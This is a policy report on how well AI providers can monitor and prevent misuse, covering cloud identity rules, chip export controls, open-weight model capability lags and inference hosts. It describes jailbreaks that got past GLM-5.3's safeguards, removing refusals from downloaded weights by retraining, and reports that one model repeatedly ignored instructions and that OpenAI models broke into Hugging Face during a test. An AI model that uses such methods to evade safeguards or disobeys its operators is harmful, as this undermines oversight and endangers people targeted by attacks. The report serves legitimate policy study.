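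Canadian senators voted 49 to 13 against an amendment that would have stopped the government from forcing providers to weaken encryption. One opponent called the amendment both an attack on the bill and unnecessary, saying the bill doesn't touch end-to-end encryption. Signal has said it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

*Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Senate committee rejected a proposal to limit the retention duty to data companies already collect. The committee did add a rule that each obligation must be necessary and proportionate, which the government opposes.

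### What AI providers can learn from it

Telephone interception met three of the four conditions for a control point. There were few carriers, the law required them to act, and they didn't have to tell criminals from everyone else because the police named the target. It failed the fourth condition, that users have no substitute, when people found one.

Most people chose free messaging apps that their friends used, not a way to escape the police, and the companies then turned encryption on for everybody. Downloadable AI models could spread in a similar way. If ordinary businesses adopt them to save money or keep data in-house, and software makers build them into everyday products, criminals will have unmonitored models without having to look for them.

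Encryption is less of a threat to AI monitoring than to telephone interception. WhatsApp can deliver a message without reading it, but a model has to process a prompt to answer it. An encrypted connection to Claude hides the prompt from the broadband company but not from Anthropic. A provider can use sealed hardware to keep itself from reading prompts, as Tinfoil does, but users can't force it to.

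The phones sold to criminals suggest that some AI misuse would again concentrate in a few services. Large models are expensive to run, so people who want one without safeguards may rent it from a service that advertises this. Such a service has servers, payment accounts and a customer list, and police could seize it or secretly run one of their own. Neither approach would reach a model that a criminal runs on their own computer.

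Stored prompts also let investigators obtain past conversations, which are lost when nobody taps a phone call. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days can hand over last week's. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. Earlier that year, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI had made the company keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, for reasons unrelated to safety. Bill C-22 may widen investigators' access, since its definition of an electronic service looks broad enough to include a chatbot, although the bill wouldn't let the government require companies to retain the content of what users send.

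A thief can steal any data that a provider keeps for its investigators. Anthropic's tamper-proof log of staff access, a kind of safeguard that Vodafone's switches lacked, should help against a dishonest employee. It would do less against a group like Salt Typhoon, which could copy the data from outside. Deleting the data after 30 days limits how much such a group could take in one break-in. Storing business customers' records in their own clouds would force the group to break into many systems, but consumers' conversations would still be in one place.

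The United States also publishes statistics on wiretapping, and AI monitoring has no equivalent. Judges and prosecutors have had to report on wiretaps since 1968, and since 2000 they have had to say whether encryption hindered them.

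## What do cloud compliance rules show?

Much of the AI industry runs on computers rented from cloud companies. Since 2021 the US government has tried to make these companies identify their customers as banks do, but the Commerce Department never finished the rule. The government got further by attaching conditions to the sale of AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad that rents a large amount of advanced computing to Chinese companies has needed an American licence. Cloud companies also see much less of what their customers do than AI providers see. A company that rents out a bare machine knows who pays for it, but not what the customer does with it.

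### From hackers' servers to AI training

Hackers often attack from rented servers, and by the time investigators have legal authority to get the rental records, they may have destroyed the evidence and moved to another server. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, to make this kind of evasion harder. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented computing and storage, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Commerce would also be able to bar accounts from a country or a reseller that hackers used heavily. The White House's order, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, gives as one of its reasons that foreign resellers help attackers "evade detection".

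Commerce missed the deadline by two and a half years. Meanwhile, in October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI directed it to add two requirements. American providers would have to make their foreign resellers check customers, and they would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Egan and Heim proposed a similar check on large AI customers the same year.

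In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which would require providers to collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and network addresses, but to verify the identity only of foreign customers. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, much as banks do. BIS left out the national identification numbers that the 2021 order had called for, because commenters had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Providers could choose their own methods as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was.

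The proposal excluded American cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries, after commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. A subsidiary might still have counted as a foreign reseller. If it didn't, the rule would have left an obvious gap for the foreign hackers it was aimed at.

### Who counts as foreign?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, objected that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without verifying everyone. The proposal carried civil and criminal penalties, so a cautious provider would have asked Americans for documents too. Anthropic had the same problem identifying foreign customers when the government barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June 2026.

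The coalition also thought the proposal covered far too many businesses. BIS defined IaaS as any service on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". The agency said this included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers, and proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic. The coalition warned that, read broadly, the proposal would require a blogging platform to identify everyone who wanted to start a blog.

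According to the coalition, Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition contrasted this with a survey of global banks that reported 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 per review. Neither set of figures is a good guide. A bank taking on a multinational client has to work out who owns it and judge its business, whereas a cloud company would mostly be checking a document. But even $39 is a lot for a small host, since a customer paying $5 a month would take eight months to bring in that much revenue.

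The most damaging objection was that the checks might not work. In September 2023 the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee concluded that identifying foreign customers would be "unlikely to decrease" hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. The committee consists largely of executives from telecoms and technology companies, so it was hardly neutral. However, the coalition pointed out that three years after the order nobody had reliable data on how often hackers used rented American servers or how much harm they did with them. The think tank ITIF supported the government's aim but called the proposed methods ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). The trade in verified Claude accounts suggests that the sceptics had a point, because people can get past a check by paying a stranger to pass it for them.

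Commerce hasn't issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's 2021 order remains in effect, so Commerce still has instructions to write the identity rule. The policy database AGORA listed the proposal as unfinished in March 2025, and in 2026 *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a guide from VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, still described the final version as yet to come. Industry opposition and the change of government probably both contributed to the delay.

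### Audits that customers ask for

Cloud companies accept demanding checks when their customers want them. For a SOC 2 report, an outside accounting firm examines how a company protects the data it holds, using criteria from the American accountants' professional body. In the more thorough version, the auditor tests whether the safeguards worked over a period of months. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but a start-up will struggle to sell software to large firms without one, because their purchasing departments ask for it. Similarly, FedRAMP, which the US government started in 2011, requires cloud companies to pass a security review only if they want to sell to federal agencies.

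These audits spread because they protect buyers, who therefore have good reason to insist on them. An identity check protects the people a buyer might attack, so no customer asks for one, and a host that introduces it may lose business to a host that hasn't. In the dispute over data retention in summer 2026, Anthropic's business customers were pushing for the company to monitor them less.

SOC 2 also has the weakness that the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, and any audit of customer checks would share it. The report doesn't cover who the company's customers are, so a host could have an excellent SOC 2 report even if many of its customers were hackers.

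### Putting the condition on the chip

Data centres need advanced chips, and American export law covers most of them, including those made abroad with American technology. This gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) some of the leverage of a large buyer. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also controlled exports of the weights of certain powerful closed models.

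Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, after the industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS didn't formally remove the rule and the special export category for model weights until November 2026.

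Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies were unsure for about a year whether this older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone to such subsidiaries in the meantime. "Bona fide" data centres could keep using the chips they already had, but Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS hadn't defined the term.

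### Renting what they could not buy

Chinese companies could use the chips without owning them. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese customer access to a chip that nobody could lawfully ship to China. BIS had long treated foreigners' use of American online software the same way, so the Fable 5 order looks like an even sharper break with its earlier practice.

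Reuters found in August 2024 that Chinese universities and research institutes were getting American cloud services through Chinese resellers. Shenzhen University, for example, had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for access to Amazon servers with restricted Nvidia chips.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Their employer had first signed the contract for the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When the data centre asked for a local customer instead, the employer registered a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

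That November the same newspaper traced about 2,300 Nvidia chips from an American server maker to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat had bought them for a data centre that would serve INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. Each company that sold the chips had a respectable customer. Renting access to chips did not count as an export, so the Chinese companies at the end of the chain were probably within the law.

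Some Chinese developers came to depend on overseas computing. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to it entirely.

### Who has to check what

BIS issued two rules in 2026 that make companies look into who uses the chips. The first, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), loosened the controls. BIS now considers applications to ship Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. In return, the exporter must give BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures and a list of the buyer's expected remote users from China, Russia, Iran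 and five other places. The buyer must screen its own cloud customers so that a military user, for example, can't rent the chips.

Buyers that rent out the chips must also promise that nobody will transfer the weights of a model trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would bar a developer that trained a model on rented H200s from publishing it for download. It is unclear whether BIS would insist on that, but several leading Chinese developers release their models by publishing them openly.

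Much depends on the Chinese buyer's honesty. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what applicants certify, but American officials can inspect a site in China only if the Chinese government cooperates. BIS also expected about 100 extra applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That presumably covers only filling in the form, since vetting a data centre's customers would take longer.

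Under the January rule, refusal was still the default for a Chinese company's subsidiaries outside China, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting H200s delivered to Shanghai than to its office in Singapore.

The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with renting by restricting what a chip may be used for after it leaves the United States. BIS has not declared that renting a chip is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts renting to such customers later needs a licence at that point. A data centre that was already renting to them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face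 future export restrictions". Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's parent company is American.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. An H200 scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold, in one data centre or in several that work as a unit.

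| Rule | Status | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification proposal, January 2024 | Never finalised | American cloud companies and their resellers | The identity of every foreign customer and its main owners |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Exporters and large data centre operators | Where chips and some model weights go, and who may use the chips |
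| H200 rule, January 2026 | In force | The exporter and the Chinese buyer | The buyer's security and its remote users |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force | Exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres | Whether Chinese or other embargoed owners are behind a customer, and how much computing it gets |

The Malaysian case shows how the November rule might work. If the 300 servers held the usual eight chips each, and the chips were about as powerful as an H200, they would have totalled roughly 38 million points, three times the threshold. Using a local company with Malaysian directors would not have avoided the rule, because the data centre had asked for that arrangement and BIS counts deliberately ignoring the facts as knowledge. A company that hid its ownership better might still avoid the rule, as might one that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

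The November rule doesn't appear to cover chips that never leave the United States, because the licence depends on an export. The 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies identify customers such as a Chinese company renting those chips in Virginia. The House passed a remote access bill in January, but it has not become law.

### What a landlord can see

How much a cloud company can see depends on what it rents out. If it runs the model as a service, it receives the prompts, as OpenAI does. If it rents out a virtual machine, a share of a computer managed by its own software, it could technically read the memory the customer is using but normally promises not to. With a bare machine, the customer installs all the software, including the operating system, and the cloud company supplies little more than electricity, cooling and a network connection.

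Suppose a customer rents a bare server with eight chips for 30 days. The host can bill for 5,760 chip-hours, measure the server's power use, and see which network addresses the server contacts and how much data it sends to each. If the server downloads 400 gigabytes from Hugging Face on the first day and then sends and receives only a few megabytes an hour, the host can guess that the customer is running a large open-weight model. It can't see what the customer asks the model. The amount of traffic doesn't reveal the subject either, because a thousand pages of answers come to about three megabytes whether they concern billing software or breaking into a hospital's network.

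A host can usually recognise training because it keeps many chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. But the host can't always tell from network traffic where the training data came from. The engineers in Malaysia, for example, brought theirs by air.

Sealed hardware, which recent Nvidia chips offer, lets a cloud host see even less. When a customer uses it, the host can see only billing, power use and network traffic. The host can still switch the machine off, but it has very little evidence for deciding when it should.

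Hosting is also often split among several companies. According to a BIS FAQ on its data centre licences, one company may own the building, another the chips, and others may handle security or use the computing power. So the company that knows the customer may not be able to see the traffic.

The November rule has this problem in its exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products for an online shopper. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend products, but not to train a chatbot. A data centre operator that rents out bare machines can ask the retailer what the chips are for and study how heavily they are used, but it mostly has to rely on the retailer's answer.

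### Why ownership is easier to police than use

The 2024 proposal would have applied to thousands of hosts, most of which had nothing to gain from it. The November rule applies to far fewer, because a data centre needs hundreds of advanced chips to reach the threshold. Customers who rent that many are large and sign contracts. Their hosts also have a strong reason to comply, because a data centre that loses access to new Nvidia chips falls behind its competitors.

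Chinese developers still have alternatives, including Chinese-made chips, H200s under the January rule and smaller rentals spread across several hosts. If the report about Moonshot is right, these are much worse than what Moonshot has been renting, so the cloud rule would be a real constraint, at least until Chinese chips improve.

Hosts can't see what their customers run, so BIS made the customer's nationality the test, which hosts can investigate. This suits a policy of slowing down Chinese AI as a whole, but it is a poor way to find misuse. A Chinese hospital that needs a thousand chips has to go through the same licensing as a weapons laboratory, while an American criminal isn't covered.

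The rules don't cover small users either. A server with eight H200s, enough to run a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, is about 1% of the November threshold. Someone who rents one to run a downloaded model without safeguards needs no export licence, and no American rule requires the host to ask who they are.

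## How close are open-weight models, and who runs them?

The best downloadable models can do roughly what the best hosted ones could do four to eight months earlier, depending on who measures and which tasks they choose. Chinese companies publish the strongest downloadable models, and American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash use them in their products. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so most of their users rent access to a copy that someone else runs. The companies renting out access could monitor customers and refuse service much as Anthropic does, but there is little sign that they do much of this to prevent hacking.

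### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between an ability appearing in a hosted model and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates it with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model to date and found the last date on which it would have matched the best model in the world. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

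For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was higher than GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025 but lower than the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025. Going by those three scores alone, K2.6 was about five months behind the frontier, which had passed its score in mid-November.

But the scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled data and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. If K2.6 passes that test against Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-5.2 models that followed, its lag falls to about two and a half months. This lenient test gives an average lag of four months for the whole period. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months.

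Epoch gives two reasons why even its own estimate may be too low. Leading companies don't release all their strongest models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones.

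That may be part of why the US government's testers at CAISI found a longer lag. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have trained on. The comparison with Epoch isn't exact, since CAISI judged a single model and Epoch took the best open model on each day.

### Why the answer depends on the task

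In June 2026 Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5.2. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, but similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post by the AI software vendor Doubleword, found that the lag varied more widely across 18 measures. The average lag had stayed just under five months throughout the period it studied, but the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, and on most of the other measures it had grown somewhat.

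The gap also depends on the length of the task. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. The other test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. On that test GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

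The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. Either way, a lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. The institute warned that its result covers progress only up to February 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen in April 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a GPT model only 3.4 months old, with a score of 51 on another general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But Claude Fable 5, released the same month as GLM-5.2, scored 60.

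### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 appeared on Moonshot's own service on 16 July 2026, and conclusions about it differed widely. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report on it "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi put K3 at least four months behind and more likely six.

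UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, then jointly examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control of the target | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
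| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 performed clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best models. It completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once someone had got it inside the network. The test network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack.

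This is consistent with Arena's result, because K3 was much better at building a web page than at breaking into a browser.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The public version of Fable 5 has its safeguards on and passes requests to build exploits to a weaker model. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. For an ordinary criminal, then, Fable 5's lead over K3 was much smaller than the table suggests, and K3 may even have been more useful.

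GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Z.AI reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI ran the comparison itself, and if it used the public version of Fable 5, the safeguards may have lowered Fable's score.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given it only to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits if people think open models are dangerous, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

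*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, Epoch AI, October) found a larger gap, placing GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the security firm Irregular ran 13 multi-stage attack scenarios and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. The article also reported that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

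| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
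| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

None of these measurements covers Claude Fable 5.2, and they are weak evidence about harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold and that little seemed to have changed a month after its weights came out. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, Lambert largely stood by this argument but was "nervous about it".

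### What it takes to run one

Memory is the main obstacle. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in fast memory, usually on graphics cards. Developers can compress each weight to four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of accuracy, so the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes. A high-end consumer graphics card holds 24 gigabytes, so the weights need 21 cards, which leaves only four gigabytes for the working memory the model uses to keep track of a conversation. An ordinary desktop computer has room for one or two cards.

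| Model | Parameters | Memory at four bits each | 24-gigabyte cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | 1 |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 1 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 3 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | 9 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 59 |

The first model in the table runs on a good laptop. K3 is too big even for a data-centre server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total.

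Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word fragment. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for instance, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. An owner can therefore keep most of such a model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper but makes the answers slower. That is tolerable for a single question but far less practical for an agent that has to take thousands of steps to break into a network.

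Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding by Epoch that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, a gaming computer can now run a model comparable on benchmarks to the hosted models of late 2025, the generation that the espionage group used in Anthropic's best-known case. It may not do as well in a long attack, because in the British tests GLM-5.2 kept up better on short tasks than on long ones.

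Some organisations run large models themselves. Airbnb does, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* mentions AI researchers who ran GLM-5.2 on their own clusters because it was faster there than on public services. Everyone else uses an inference host, a company that runs the models on its own machines, charges per token (a word fragment), and spreads the cost of the hardware over many customers. Using a hosted model can be very cheap. The UK institute estimated that one long run on its simulated network, at the developers' list prices, would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

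### Counting the users

Nobody knows what share of AI use goes to open-weight models, because each dataset leaves out a large part of it.

OpenRouter, which passes requests on to more than 400 models, can count the tokens it handles. By late June 2026, GLM-5.2 was among its ten most-used models, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). A December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put open-weight models at about a third of its traffic. OpenRouter's users are probably keener on open models than most people, because they choose a router to switch between models. Its counts also leave out use of the ChatGPT app, access bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models run privately.

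Surveys of businesses give lower figures. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open models handled 13% of companies' AI workloads, down from 19% half a year earlier. Unlike router data, a survey can include models that a company runs itself, but only if the manager who answers knows about them. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic. Both estimates are about a year old or older and predate K3 and the GLM-5 series.

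Spending understates open models' share of use even more. Suppose two customers each use 100 million tokens, one on Opus 4.6 and the other on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The open-weight model has half the traffic but, at the prices above, 1.4% of the spending. A company that downloads a model pays its developer nothing.

### The House investigation

The best evidence about private use comes from a seven-month congressional investigation. The Republican chairmen of two House committees published its findings on 20 November 2026 in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The chairmen's staff obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open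 weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. The company thought replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

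Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. The chairmen concede that running the models in America greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They worry more about dependence. They compare the models to the Huawei equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

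The report is weak evidence of how common this is, because it rests mainly on three companies, its authors favour restrictions, and part of it is classified. But the chairmen's first finding, that much of the use is hard to track, seems right. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without saying where it came from. When Airbnb's assistant answers a guest, neither Alibaba nor any American model developer sees the question. Airbnb could monitor the assistant and has ordinary commercial reasons to, but an AI regulator would have to know to ask Airbnb about it.

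### Hubs, hosts and routers

An open-weight model still reaches most users through other companies, and each of them could act as a control point.

The first is the publisher, which has most of its power before it publishes. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it did safety work, and gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. This is a brief version of trusted access. After publication, a publisher can still set conditions through its licence. TechInformed reported that Moonshot released K3's weights under custom terms, and the House chairmen say that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate a separate agreement. Such terms work on companies with legal departments, but a ransomware gang can ignore them.

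People then download the weights from a model hub, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Publishers on Hugging Face can require users to log in and accept conditions first, but anyone can download gpt-oss-120b without an account. Hugging Face could take down a dangerous model, but it could still be available on other hubs, such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China.

Inference hosts are better placed, since they could run the same kind of classifier that Anthropic does, but the evidence suggests that they do little of this for hacking. The British institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without using the developers' own services, and safeguards barely hindered it. This is only suggestive evidence about hosts, since the institute may have used its own machines. Moonshot's case is clearer. The government testers published their results on K3 before its weights were due to be released,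 so they had presumably used a copy hosted by Moonshot or a partner. Whoever hosted it could have blocked their requests, but let them attempt everything.

Hosts have little incentive to be stricter, because one that adds a biology filter may lose customers to one that hasn't, as with identity checks at cloud companies. American policy doesn't counter this incentive. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks so far doesn't cover open models.

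Routers make it even easier to move between hosts, because a customer can switch by changing one line of a request. A router could also refuse to serve someone on any of its hosts, which would be a strong control if everybody used the same router.

This looser system gives refused users an exact substitute, but when the model is enormous, it comes closer to meeting another condition for a control point, that there are few operators. Few companies can serve K3 well, so a regulator would have a fairly short list of hosts to deal with as long as only models of that size have a given ability. The list becomes useless once a smaller model has the same ability.

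### Safeguards that come off

Once someone downloads a model's weights, the main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which has performed poorly in tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped with building exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

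Those tests measured how easily an outsider can get a model to help by prompting it. Someone who has the weights can also train the refusals away, which the UK institute says is often easy. The House chairmen estimate that doing so for GLM-5.3 takes a few thousand dollars of computing. That is more than the $200 it once took for Llama 2, but a criminal group that can run the model can afford it. One person can also remove the refusals and share the altered copy with everyone else, and Z.AI cannot recall that copy or the original.

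The same permanence protects honest users. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 from a company that has built a product on it, the way Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from its customers. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

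## Which misuse does API control still stop, and for how long?

API control probably still prevents a fair share of the misuse that needs the strongest models, such as building new exploits for well-defended software. It prevents little mass fraud, because small downloadable models already write convincing scam messages. It also prevents little of what governments do on their own servers. Providers are losing the ability to prevent hacking by people with few skills, as a series of intrusions at South Korean banks showed in autumn 2026. For any one ability, the protection lasts about as long as open-weight models take to catch up, now four to eight months, plus the time attackers take to switch to them.

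### A formula for prevented misuse

Three numbers decide how much misuse a provider prevents:

share of misuse prevented = c × p × (1 − d)

Here c is the share of attempts that pass through a monitored API, p is the chance that the provider stops such an attempt in time, and d is displacement, the share of stopped users who get the same result elsewhere.

Suppose 100 people each try to misuse AI. Eighty go through a monitored API, and the provider stops half of them. If a quarter of those 40 succeed with another model, the provider has prevented 30 attempts (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30). If the share who succeed with another model rises to 90%, the provider has prevented only four (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04).

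These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured c, p or d for any kind of misuse. But the formula shows how much the benefit of better monitoring depends on d. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 prevents 15 more attempts in 100 when d is 0.25, but only two more when d is 0.9.

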